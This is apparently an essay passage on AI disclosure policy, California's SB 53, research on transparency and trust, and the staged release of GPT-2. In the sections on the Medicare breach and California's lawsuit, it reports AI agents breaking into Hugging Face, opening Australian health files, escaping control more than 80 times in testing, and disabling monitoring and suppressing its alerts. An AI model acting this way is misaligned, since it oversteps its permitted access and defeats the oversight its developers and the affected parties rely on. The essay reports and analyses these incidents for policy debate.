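Safety frameworks have fared worse. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to the field being new.

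No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" that have no measurable meaning. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so a company could consider a pause, decide against it, and still comply. Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification, and without a log of the changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision was sensible or the company was backing away from its commitments.

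The rating's makers acknowledge its limits. They scored what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it wrote. They gave credit for the presence of a commitment rather than its quality, and some of the scoring was a matter of judgement. One of them had also helped write the risk management model behind the criteria, and a different model might have produced a different ranking. Even with these limits, the quotations that accompany each score show that the companies' wording is vague. A reader cannot use a framework this vague to work out what the company should have done with a given test result, and so cannot tell whether the system card contradicts it.

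### Disclosure as the main rule

A government could require better reports if voluntary ones are patchy and vague. The most developed case for making disclosure the main duty of AI companies starts from the premise that we don't know what else to require. Anthropic argued in July 2025 that methods for evaluating models go out of date within months, so a law that prescribed particular tests would soon require the wrong ones. It proposed instead requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards and to certify that they follow the framework. Its example thresholds for size were annual revenue of about $100 million or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion.

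Unlike voluntary disclosure, the proposal would prevent companies from stopping publication when it became inconvenient, and it would make lying about compliance with a framework illegal. Because existing laws protect employees who report a breach of the law, an employee who knew that a system card left out three failed tests might then be able to report it without losing her job. Such employees are among the few people who could catch the selective reporting described above.

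Anthropic would have found such a law easy to comply with. It says its own policy is similar to the framework it describes, and it had the highest score in SaferAI's rating, though only 34%. A law that makes current practice mandatory also preserves its weaknesses, unless someone later raises the standard.

In 2025, California passed a law of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It is a narrower successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law dropped some of the most disputed provisions, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

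Those developers must publish a framework and follow it, and must also publish a report on each new model. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists what the framework has to address, including how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents. The law therefore covers internal deployment, which a system card issued at release may omit. But it mostly requires developers to describe their approach, and lets them decide how demanding it should be.

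The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework. The maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Companies also have an incentive to make vague promises, because a company that makes precise ones is easier to fine than one that promises to act "as appropriate".

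### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which grew out of a working group set up after the veto and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops the argument. AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report's answer is a law that lets companies design their own safety practices, since they know most about their models, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws.

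This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it doesn't show that disclosure is enough, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't claim that it is. They call SB 53 a first step and write that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state has therefore trusted the companies before it can fully verify what they say. The contributors know the companies and the state government well. One has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under the law. Their closeness to the subject is useful, but it is worth bearing in mind when the report recommends patience.

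The approach also depends on how long verification takes. If the state takes a year to discover that a company's monitoring didn't work, it can write a better rule for the next model, but that rule won't help the people harmed in the meantime.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare files

Incidents are a harder test of disclosure than system cards, because a company has more to lose by reporting them. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after logging it.

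OpenAI told Australia nothing during those 83 days that it could have used to look for damage, close the gap or warn anyone. When OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian government still hadn't heard about the break-in that affected it.

The two parts of the delay call for different remedies. For up to 54 days, OpenAI may not have known about the incident. Better monitoring would help with that, but a duty to report wouldn't, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. The remaining 29 days are a matter of disclosure. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what the agent had reached and whom to tell, but a government whose health data is involved would presumably prefer an incomplete warning in August to a fuller one in September.

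SB 53 might not have shortened the wait. As passed, it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition covers a loss of control over a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that opens government health files without injuring anyone may well fall outside both categories. Even if the law covered it, the developer would report it to California, and Australia would hear only if somebody passed the report on.

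On 16 September, six days after the email to Australia, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, citing Reuters, reports that the company promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This promise is broader than the statutory duty and would cover the Australian breach, but it is voluntary, and only OpenAI knows how many incidents it has to disclose.

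### California's suit against OpenAI

Two months later, on 16 November, California sued the company. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations made "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on any of them.

Both sides accept that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

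Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that this number refers to losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 attacks. An agent can escape its limits without harming anyone. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The state cites the Australian breach in response.

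The charge of misleading the public concerns statements like the one in the last row of the system card table, that staff monitored the model closely during internal testing. If the state proves its case, OpenAI gave the same assurances it would have given if its controls had worked, and outsiders could not have known that they had failed until an agent turned up on someone else's servers. The complaint brings its two claims under older California laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not directly under SB 53. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its conduct and give up profits.

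The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed since the attack. The California Attorney General's Office says that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Both accounts could be largely true, since a company can publish a great deal about one incident and very little about others. If the state's account is right, a hospital that sent OpenAI a list of questions could hardly expect to learn more than the state did.

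The suit may also lead companies to disclose less. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring and suppressed its alerts. OpenAI complains that he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A rival that had said nothing about such agents would have given him less evidence to cite. This is a reason to require incident reports from every large developer, so that candor doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

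A court can compel companies to disclose information that they would not put in a published report. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the parties' duty to hand over evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this will happen only if the parties don't settle first.

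## Whether openness makes people trust, and trust well

Companies and governments often publish information in the hope that people will trust them more. It matters whether disclosure raises trust, and also whether it helps people tell when trust is deserved. People should trust less when the evidence is bad, so a disclosure that lowers trust may be useful.

### O'Neill's objection and the replies to it

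The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, observed that trust in Britain seemed to have receded while transparency advanced. She thought reformers should have targeted deception rather than secrecy, because deception destroys trust and secrecy often doesn't. Friends, for example, trust each other without knowing everything about each other's private lives. Publishing information doesn't stop people from deceiving, and it makes some people less frank because they know that everyone will read what they write. Her examples include head teachers who write bland, uninformative reports.

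O'Neill argued that people need information they can check, which means being able to trace a claim to its source, question that source and test the claim. Publishing large numbers of technical documents doesn't make this possible. Where people can't check for themselves, she wanted institutions to account for their work to others with the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it.

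O'Neill was just as critical of audit, so her argument doesn't clearly support reviewing AI models before release. She described hospitals that concentrated on waiting lists because officials measured them, even where other things mattered more. A safety review that rewards good scores on a fixed set of tests could distort a developer's work in the same way. The public also has to trust the reviewer, and O'Neill saw no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians.

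O'Neill's historical observation is the weakest part of her argument. Trust may have receded because publication exposed real failures, in which case transparency was working. She also doubted that trust had fallen much. People told pollsters that they didn't trust hospital consultants, then got cross when their operations were delayed. If people only said that they trusted less, there was no real decline for transparency to have caused.

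A better reply is that openness is worth having even if it makes nobody more trusting. *Between too much and too little*, a post on the blog DemocracySpot, points out that constitutional checks and balances rest on distrust of the people in power. Openness also seems to improve conduct. *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018), a meta-analysis pooling the results of 56 studies, found that transparency reduces government corruption by a small but statistically significant amount. The effect was substantially larger for financial transparency and online publication than for freedom of information laws.

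This reply succeeds for governments, and probably for AI developers wherever outsiders can detect misconduct, but it leaves O'Neill's claim about trust itself untouched.

### Whether disclosure raises trust

Evidence on government suggests that openness raises trust slightly. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) pooled 436 results from 49 studies and found an average positive effect of 0.13, which is small by the usual standards of such studies. The effect was weaker when governments published information online and when they disclosed how they made decisions. Compared with other forms of openness, online publication thus seems better at curbing corruption but worse at raising trust, although the two meta-analyses may define online publication differently.

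Even a correlation of 0.13 may be too high. In a thesis at Bocconi University, Ripamonti warns that many observational studies measure transparency and trust from the same source, such as the same respondents. People who like the government may rate it highly on everything, which would produce a correlation even if transparency had no effect on trust. Experiments avoid this problem and give more ambiguous results. The three experiments in *Transparency and trust* found that transparency did not raise trust in a government organisation, and could lower it when people were disappointed by how little they were told. Cucciniello and colleagues (2017) reviewed 187 publications from 25 years and likewise concluded that transparency is better at reducing corruption than at creating trust.

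In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person or firm that used it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as adding that a human had checked the output, didn't prevent the loss of trust. *New article in OBHDP* (2025), a summary from the journal that published the work, reports that the effect held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

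These experiments tested reactions to people and firms that admit to using AI, not to developers that publish facts about a model, such as its error rate or safety test results. The trust penalty for admitting AI use seems to come from how it makes people look. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, found that people who disclosed AI use seemed less typical, less committed to their work and less authentic. A developer that publishes a system card isn't admitting that it let a machine do its job, so there is little reason to expect the same reaction. Even disclosing AI use doesn't always carry the penalty. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted news writing, found that only some forms of disclosure created a conflict between readers' wish for transparency and their trust.

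Two of Schilke's remarks to Ober bear on AI companies. He said that people who reveal something that reflects badly on them can lose more trust for what they revealed than they gain for revealing it. He also said that trust falls furthest when somebody else exposes them. A company with a fault to report therefore has to weigh a sure loss of trust from reporting it against a larger loss if someone else exposes it. If, for example, a report would lower trust by 20 points and exposure would lower it by 30, silence would preserve more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds.

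### Whether information helps people judge an AI system

A disclosure can be useful without changing average trust if it helps people rely on the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong and recording when they follow it.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with the help of an AI system that looked at photographs and specifications. Some participants saw only the system's overall advice, while others also saw the separate assessments it had made from each. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to follow it. Seeing the assessments agree still made people follow the advice more often, while seeing them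 disagree made no difference.

This is close to a direct test of warranted trust, and participants failed it by relying more on a system that had not become more reliable. Written explanations did better, raising appropriate reliance by about 2 to 4 percentage points. However, they did not help people catch mistakes, as participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

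A system card informs people about the model as a whole before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of information on 418 people in Britain. Each participant rated an AI system's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Beforehand, some received very little information about the system, while others saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal. The researchers compared people's ratings with the system's actual performance.

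Examples alone made no reliable difference. Disclosing the limitation had a small and inconsistent effect, and only on ratings of individual predictions. Differences in the information people received added about 3 percentage points to the explained variation in how inaccurate these trust ratings were, while the particular set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31%.

I think Ventura and colleagues go too far in inferring that experience with the system matters more than what people hear about it beforehand. The system performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap between rating and performance would vary between sets even if everyone always gave the same rating. Differences between sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. Participants also never learned which predictions were correct, which may be why their judgement did not improve over the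 15 cases. A hospital that compares an AI tool's summaries with its own records gets that feedback.

Some evidence points the other way. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with an AI system and found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. It also credits "model facts" labels, proposed by Sendak and colleagues in 2020, with improving clinicians' trust calibration, though the 2020 article presented a label design and did not test it. This pattern is consistent with O'Neill's view, because an explanation that points to evidence gives people something to check. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which the ability to independently verify a claim predicted reliance better than explanations did.

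### When the more honest company looks worse

Suppose two companies offer a hospital tools for summarising patient records, and both tools sometimes leave out allergies. The first company discovers this and publishes a frank report. The second says nothing. The hospital loses confidence in the first company and is tempted to buy from the second.

Whether the hospital is making a mistake depends on what it is trying to judge. Suppose 40% of such tools have a serious fault and companies' own tests find 90% of these faults. Half the companies publish every fault they find and the other half publish none, and the hospital can't tell in advance which companies publish.

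Out of 1,000 companies, 500 are candid and 500 are secretive, and 200 in each group have a faulty tool. The candid companies find and report 180 of their 200 faults. The other 820 companies, 320 candid and 500 secretive, report nothing. They include 20 candid companies that missed their fault and 200 secretive ones that missed or concealed theirs, so a company that reports nothing has a 27% chance of having a faulty tool (220 out of 820). The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

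| | Company that reported a fault | Company that reported nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that its present tool is faulty | 100% | 27% |
| Chance that it is a candid company | 100% | 39% |
| Chance that its next version is faulty, if it reports no fault | 6% | 30% |

The hospital is right to trust the first company's current tool less, and it shouldn't use that tool where a missing allergy could hurt someone. Its higher opinion of the second company's tool is reasonable given the evidence, but wrong. However, the hospital should now have more trust in what the first company says about its tools. If neither company reports a fault in its next version, that will be a good sign about the first company's tool but very little evidence about the second's.

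The first company's next version is plausibly more likely than average to have a serious fault, because the earlier fault is also a sign of careless engineering. But the company's silence would be less reassuring than its rival's only if that chance roughly doubled, from 40% to over 80%.

A buyer who combines all of this into a single impression of each company will prefer the second. Ordinary people may well do that. In the skin-lesion study, participants' ratings of their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy were very highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93). If enough customers leave the first company, it will learn to keep quiet about faults, and its openness will not have made anyone's tool safer. The hospital could avoid this by keeping the first company on its list while the fault is repaired. A stronger remedy is for somebody to confirm that *both* companies report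 the faults they find, because the second company's silence would then be as good a sign as the first's that it had found none.

### Regulators and expert buyers

Most of this evidence comes from members of the public who spent a short time on an artificial task. A hospital's purchasing committee can take weeks, question the supplier and run its own trial, and a regulator may also be able to demand documents. Both should be better than these participants at using detailed disclosures, though the experiments don't show how much better. A doctor who glances at a summary between appointments is much more like the participants, even if the committee chose the tool well.

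Experts may also want different information than the public does. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who both built and used systems of several AI agents. Some wanted developers to see the inner workings so they could find faults, but thought end users needed a clear statement of what the system couldn't do. The sample is small and comes from one employer, but the interviews suggest that a document written to reassure the public may be of little use to a regulator.

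However, experts do not always treat candid companies fairly. Ober reports that even people who knew AI well and used it often penalized others for disclosing that they used it. A regulator also has its own reasons to pursue the company that has supplied the most evidence against itself, and OpenAI complains that California has done this.

### What the public says it wants

Four recent American polls show strong support for testing before release. Advocacy groups commissioned two of them, AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) and ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The others are Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

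| Poll | Sample | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Whether companies should have to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release, or could choose to | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| ARI | 750 Republican voters, May 2026 | Whether the law should require "independent security testing", companies should "voluntarily test their own systems", or there should be no testing standards | Required 71%, voluntary 17%, none 12% |
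| Vigers and Lall | US adults | Who should test AI systems for safety before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Two separate questions: whether to make companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing", and whether to require independent review before deployment | 89% support for each |

The wording of some poll questions probably raised support. Just before its question on testing, ARI asked people to choose between one official's remark about letting the private sector "cook" and another's promise to keep things safe. But the majorities are large, and Verasight, which paid for its own poll, found even broader support.

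None of these questions made people choose between published test results and prior review. The matching 89% figures suggest that most Americans want both, and are not evidence that they would accept disclosure as a substitute for review. It is less clear whom people would trust to do the reviewing. When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

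## Whether withholding a model is legitimate research practice

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because it feared misuse. This broke with the custom in machine learning, where researchers expect one another to share advances so that others can evaluate and build on them, as the think tank CNAS explains in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). Critics accused OpenAI of bad science and of courting publicity, while defenders praised its caution. Their arguments cover most of what people still say about withholding models. OpenAI published the full model nine months later, so their predictions can be compared with what happened.

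### The GPT-2 case

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved, and it could continue a given opening for several paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that about half of GPT-2's attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, but that it also made mistakes such as describing fires under water. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

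OpenAI published a research paper and a version of the model about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first. It promised to discuss the policy publicly again in six months. In May it switched to staged release.

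| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published the research paper |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger versions with partners; published sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months; published a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2's texts |

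OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The final release date comes from Synced (2019), an AI news site.

Four outside institutions studied the models. In a survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the survey measured what a human and the model could do together. In August, OpenAI announced that it was releasing the 774-million-parameter version, though it said such results had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

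Cornell later scored the credibility of the three larger versions out of 10. The 355-million version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said it was now more inclined to publish the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version. That comparison is fair once the 774-million version is public, but a developer could use the same argument to defend any number of small increases without asking whether the total increase was acceptable.

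Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and showed that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but the company had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose machines wrote 1% of a million posts, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, that would fall to about one in eleven.

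By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's students at Brown University, published their own full-size copy. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had donated. Neither Gokaslan nor Cohen had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, gathered web pages through Reddit as OpenAI had, and got results close to GPT-2's on most standard tests.

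By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, other developers had published larger ones. OpenAI still completed the last stage of its plan, partly to give the field a full example of a staged release. The example was useful, but by then withholding the model no longer prevented people from obtaining one that large.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. Perhaps the model was never very dangerous, or perhaps the delay and the warnings helped. People may also have misused it without anyone noticing, since detectors were too weak to rule this out. For most of that time, outsiders had only the smaller versions. So the case doesn't show that OpenAI's caution was needless, or that it worked.

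Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, returned to the decision in an essay five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, reports Clark's view that someone can correctly predict that something will happen but have little chance of predicting when. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20, 1/2,500 of the Brown students' estimate. He also quotes Clark's warnings against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present and against giving governments powers that they will not hand back. Clark still supported the original recommendation that governments monitor the effects of AI more systematically.

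### The argument for withholding

The argument for withholding a model has four premises:

1. The harm that release could cause is plausible and serious.
2. Nobody can undo the release.
3. Delay gives people time to build defences.
4. Nobody else will soon publish something equivalent.

OpenAI's critics did not dispute that release is irreversible, but releasing a harmless model is irreversible too. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the harm would be serious and waiting would reduce it, so the argument depends mainly on the other three premises.

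### How much harm GPT-2 could do

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Knowing about chemical weapons doesn't protect anyone from them, so society has to restrict access. Deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could deceive people by erasing executed rivals from photographs because few knew that photographs could be faked, but Photoshop has done little damage because everyone now knows this. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should make GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible.

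Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He thought awareness would help less with text than with pictures, because people use pictures mostly to support a claim but use language to make it. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking public support. Someone had flooded a US regulator with fake comments against net neutrality rules. People could tell the comments were fake because they were almost identical, but with GPT-2, a campaign could vary every comment at almost no cost.

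Zelikman's argument is stronger than Zhang's. Readers who know that comments may be fake still can't tell which ones are, and if they distrust them all, honest writers lose their audience too. Websites could make users prove who they are, but people would lose their anonymity, and at the time only about 0.1% of Twitter's users had verified accounts. Zhang's argument would be even weaker for a model that can break into computers, the concern that later led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview.

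Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be misused. In the story OpenAI showcased, unicorns have one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. But a fake comment may be only two sentences long, and most of Cornell's readers found even whole articles credible. Zhang added that OpenAI had not shown GPT-2 to be better than models that were already public. In reply, Zelikman cited GPT-2's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage. Results are usually given as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on LAMBADA, where the previous record was 99. The improvement was much smaller on a collection of Wikipedia articles, where GPT-2 scored 17.5 and the previous record was 18.3, and some of those articles overlapped with its training data.

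The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, made a more damaging objection, that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them. The company did not estimate how likely each misuse was, or how much it would add to the propaganda people already write by hand. The harm was plausible, but in February nobody had measured how serious it might be. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, had warned that such models could drown out all other speech online. Yet he wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that a proper analysis would need people from several fields, and he declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

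### What the delay achieved

EFF thought that waiting would make things worse, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model in the meantime while everyone else understood the danger less well. Vanya Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, and that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output.

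OpenAI's experience only partly supports Cohen. In May, the company published sample texts from every size of GPT-2, which gave outsiders material for building detectors without the weights. OpenAI built the detector it released in November by further training RoBERTa, a model Facebook had already published, on GPT-2's texts. So people who wanted to build detectors needed samples and a published model, though not necessarily GPT-2. But OpenAI conceded part of Cohen's point when it gave better detection as a reason for finally releasing the full weights.

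Zelikman hoped the delay would give lawmakers time to respond. He said he would have favoured a fixed delay if he could have named how long the law and the research community would need to deal with the problem, but he admitted that he couldn't. OpenAI testified before Congress, but its August timeline of events lists no new law.

OpenAI and its partners mostly gained knowledge from the delay. In February the company could only guess whether readers would believe GPT-2's text and whether software could detect it, and by November it had figures for both. Getting those figures was a good reason to wait some months. But they didn't provide a defence, and by OpenAI's own standard there was still no adequate detector when the wait ended.

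### Whether others would publish first

Replications of GPT-2 weakened the case for withholding it more than anything else did. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce, but that many interested parties could reproduce it, as two students had. They also thought their copy would help people detect machine-written text.

Some other developers did hold back. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover released their models in stages, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. Connor Leahy, who had built his own copy of GPT-2, decided not to release it. He explains in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might save somebody much of the computing needed for a better one, and that publishing it would undermine his message.

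But restraint has to be nearly universal to work. If five groups can publish a model and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 33% (0.8⁵). In this case, a release by students at Brown was enough to undermine the restraint of others.

Zelikman had predicted in February's debate that a copy would appear within months, but he defended withholding the model anyway. He conceded that the governments and large companies with most to gain from GPT-2 were the ones most able to build their own. Withholding therefore kept the model mainly from people who lacked $50,000 or the skill to build a copy. That might slow a spammer but would hardly hinder a state that runs disinformation campaigns. Zelikman took this as an argument for laws on how companies may use such models. That is reasonable, but without those laws, withholding would do little against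 the most dangerous users.

### A claim that nobody can replicate

Even if withholding GPT-2 prevented some harm, it might still have been poor science. Zhang argued that publishing code keeps researchers honest, because others can test their extraordinary claims. He wrote that people believed OpenAI about GPT-2 because it had published its earlier work. A laboratory without that record could make the same announcement about a model that didn't work.

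OpenAI made two claims that need separate treatment. One was that GPT-2 performed better than earlier models on certain tests. The Brown replication independently supported that claim without using the withheld weights. It took six months and was harder than necessary, because OpenAI's paper said little about how the company had cleaned its data, and Gokaslan and colleagues could not reach its authors about this and other details despite several attempts. Answering them might have made misuse slightly easier, but it would have made the comparison much more exact. The researchers' substitute for OpenAI's training data attracted wide interest again after chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), so there was clearly demand for what OpenAI had withheld.

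Outsiders were far less able to test the other claim, that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to publish. This claim also flattered OpenAI, because a dangerous model is presumably a powerful one. OpenAI briefed selected journalists, who agreed not to publish before a set time. Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, knew of journalists who had seen the large model but of no outside researchers who had. Headlines then announced an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous and were more concerned about text generators in general, but by then the headlines had reached far more people than any correction would.

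A company that withholds a result therefore faces a dilemma. If others can replicate the result from what the company publishes, withholding gains only a little time, and if they can't, they have no good reason to believe it. The company can avoid this by letting independent people examine the model without making it public. OpenAI moved toward this when it gave its partners the full model, but only after the decision to withhold it had made headlines.

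### Software flaws and bird flu

Researchers in other fields also hold back dangerous results, and their practices are a fairer standard for OpenAI than immediate publication of everything.

OpenAI described its decision as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Under this practice, a person who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, waits while the maker repairs it, and then publishes. The wait usually has a limit. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. The deadline stops a maker from ignoring the report or keeping the flaw secret to avoid embarrassment.

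EFF objected that none of this fitted GPT-2, because no outside maker could fix people's tendency to believe what they read and OpenAI had announced no date for a full release. The objection is sound, though EFF left out OpenAI's promise of a public discussion in six months. Another difference is that OpenAI built the model, judged how dangerous it was and chose how long to withhold it, whereas the finder of a software flaw and the software's maker are usually different people with different interests, so each can check the other.

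The dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012 involved a more serious danger. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011, after reading the manuscripts, an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments the following month.

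In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The advisory board read revised versions in March and changed its advice, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The journals had published both in full by the end of June.

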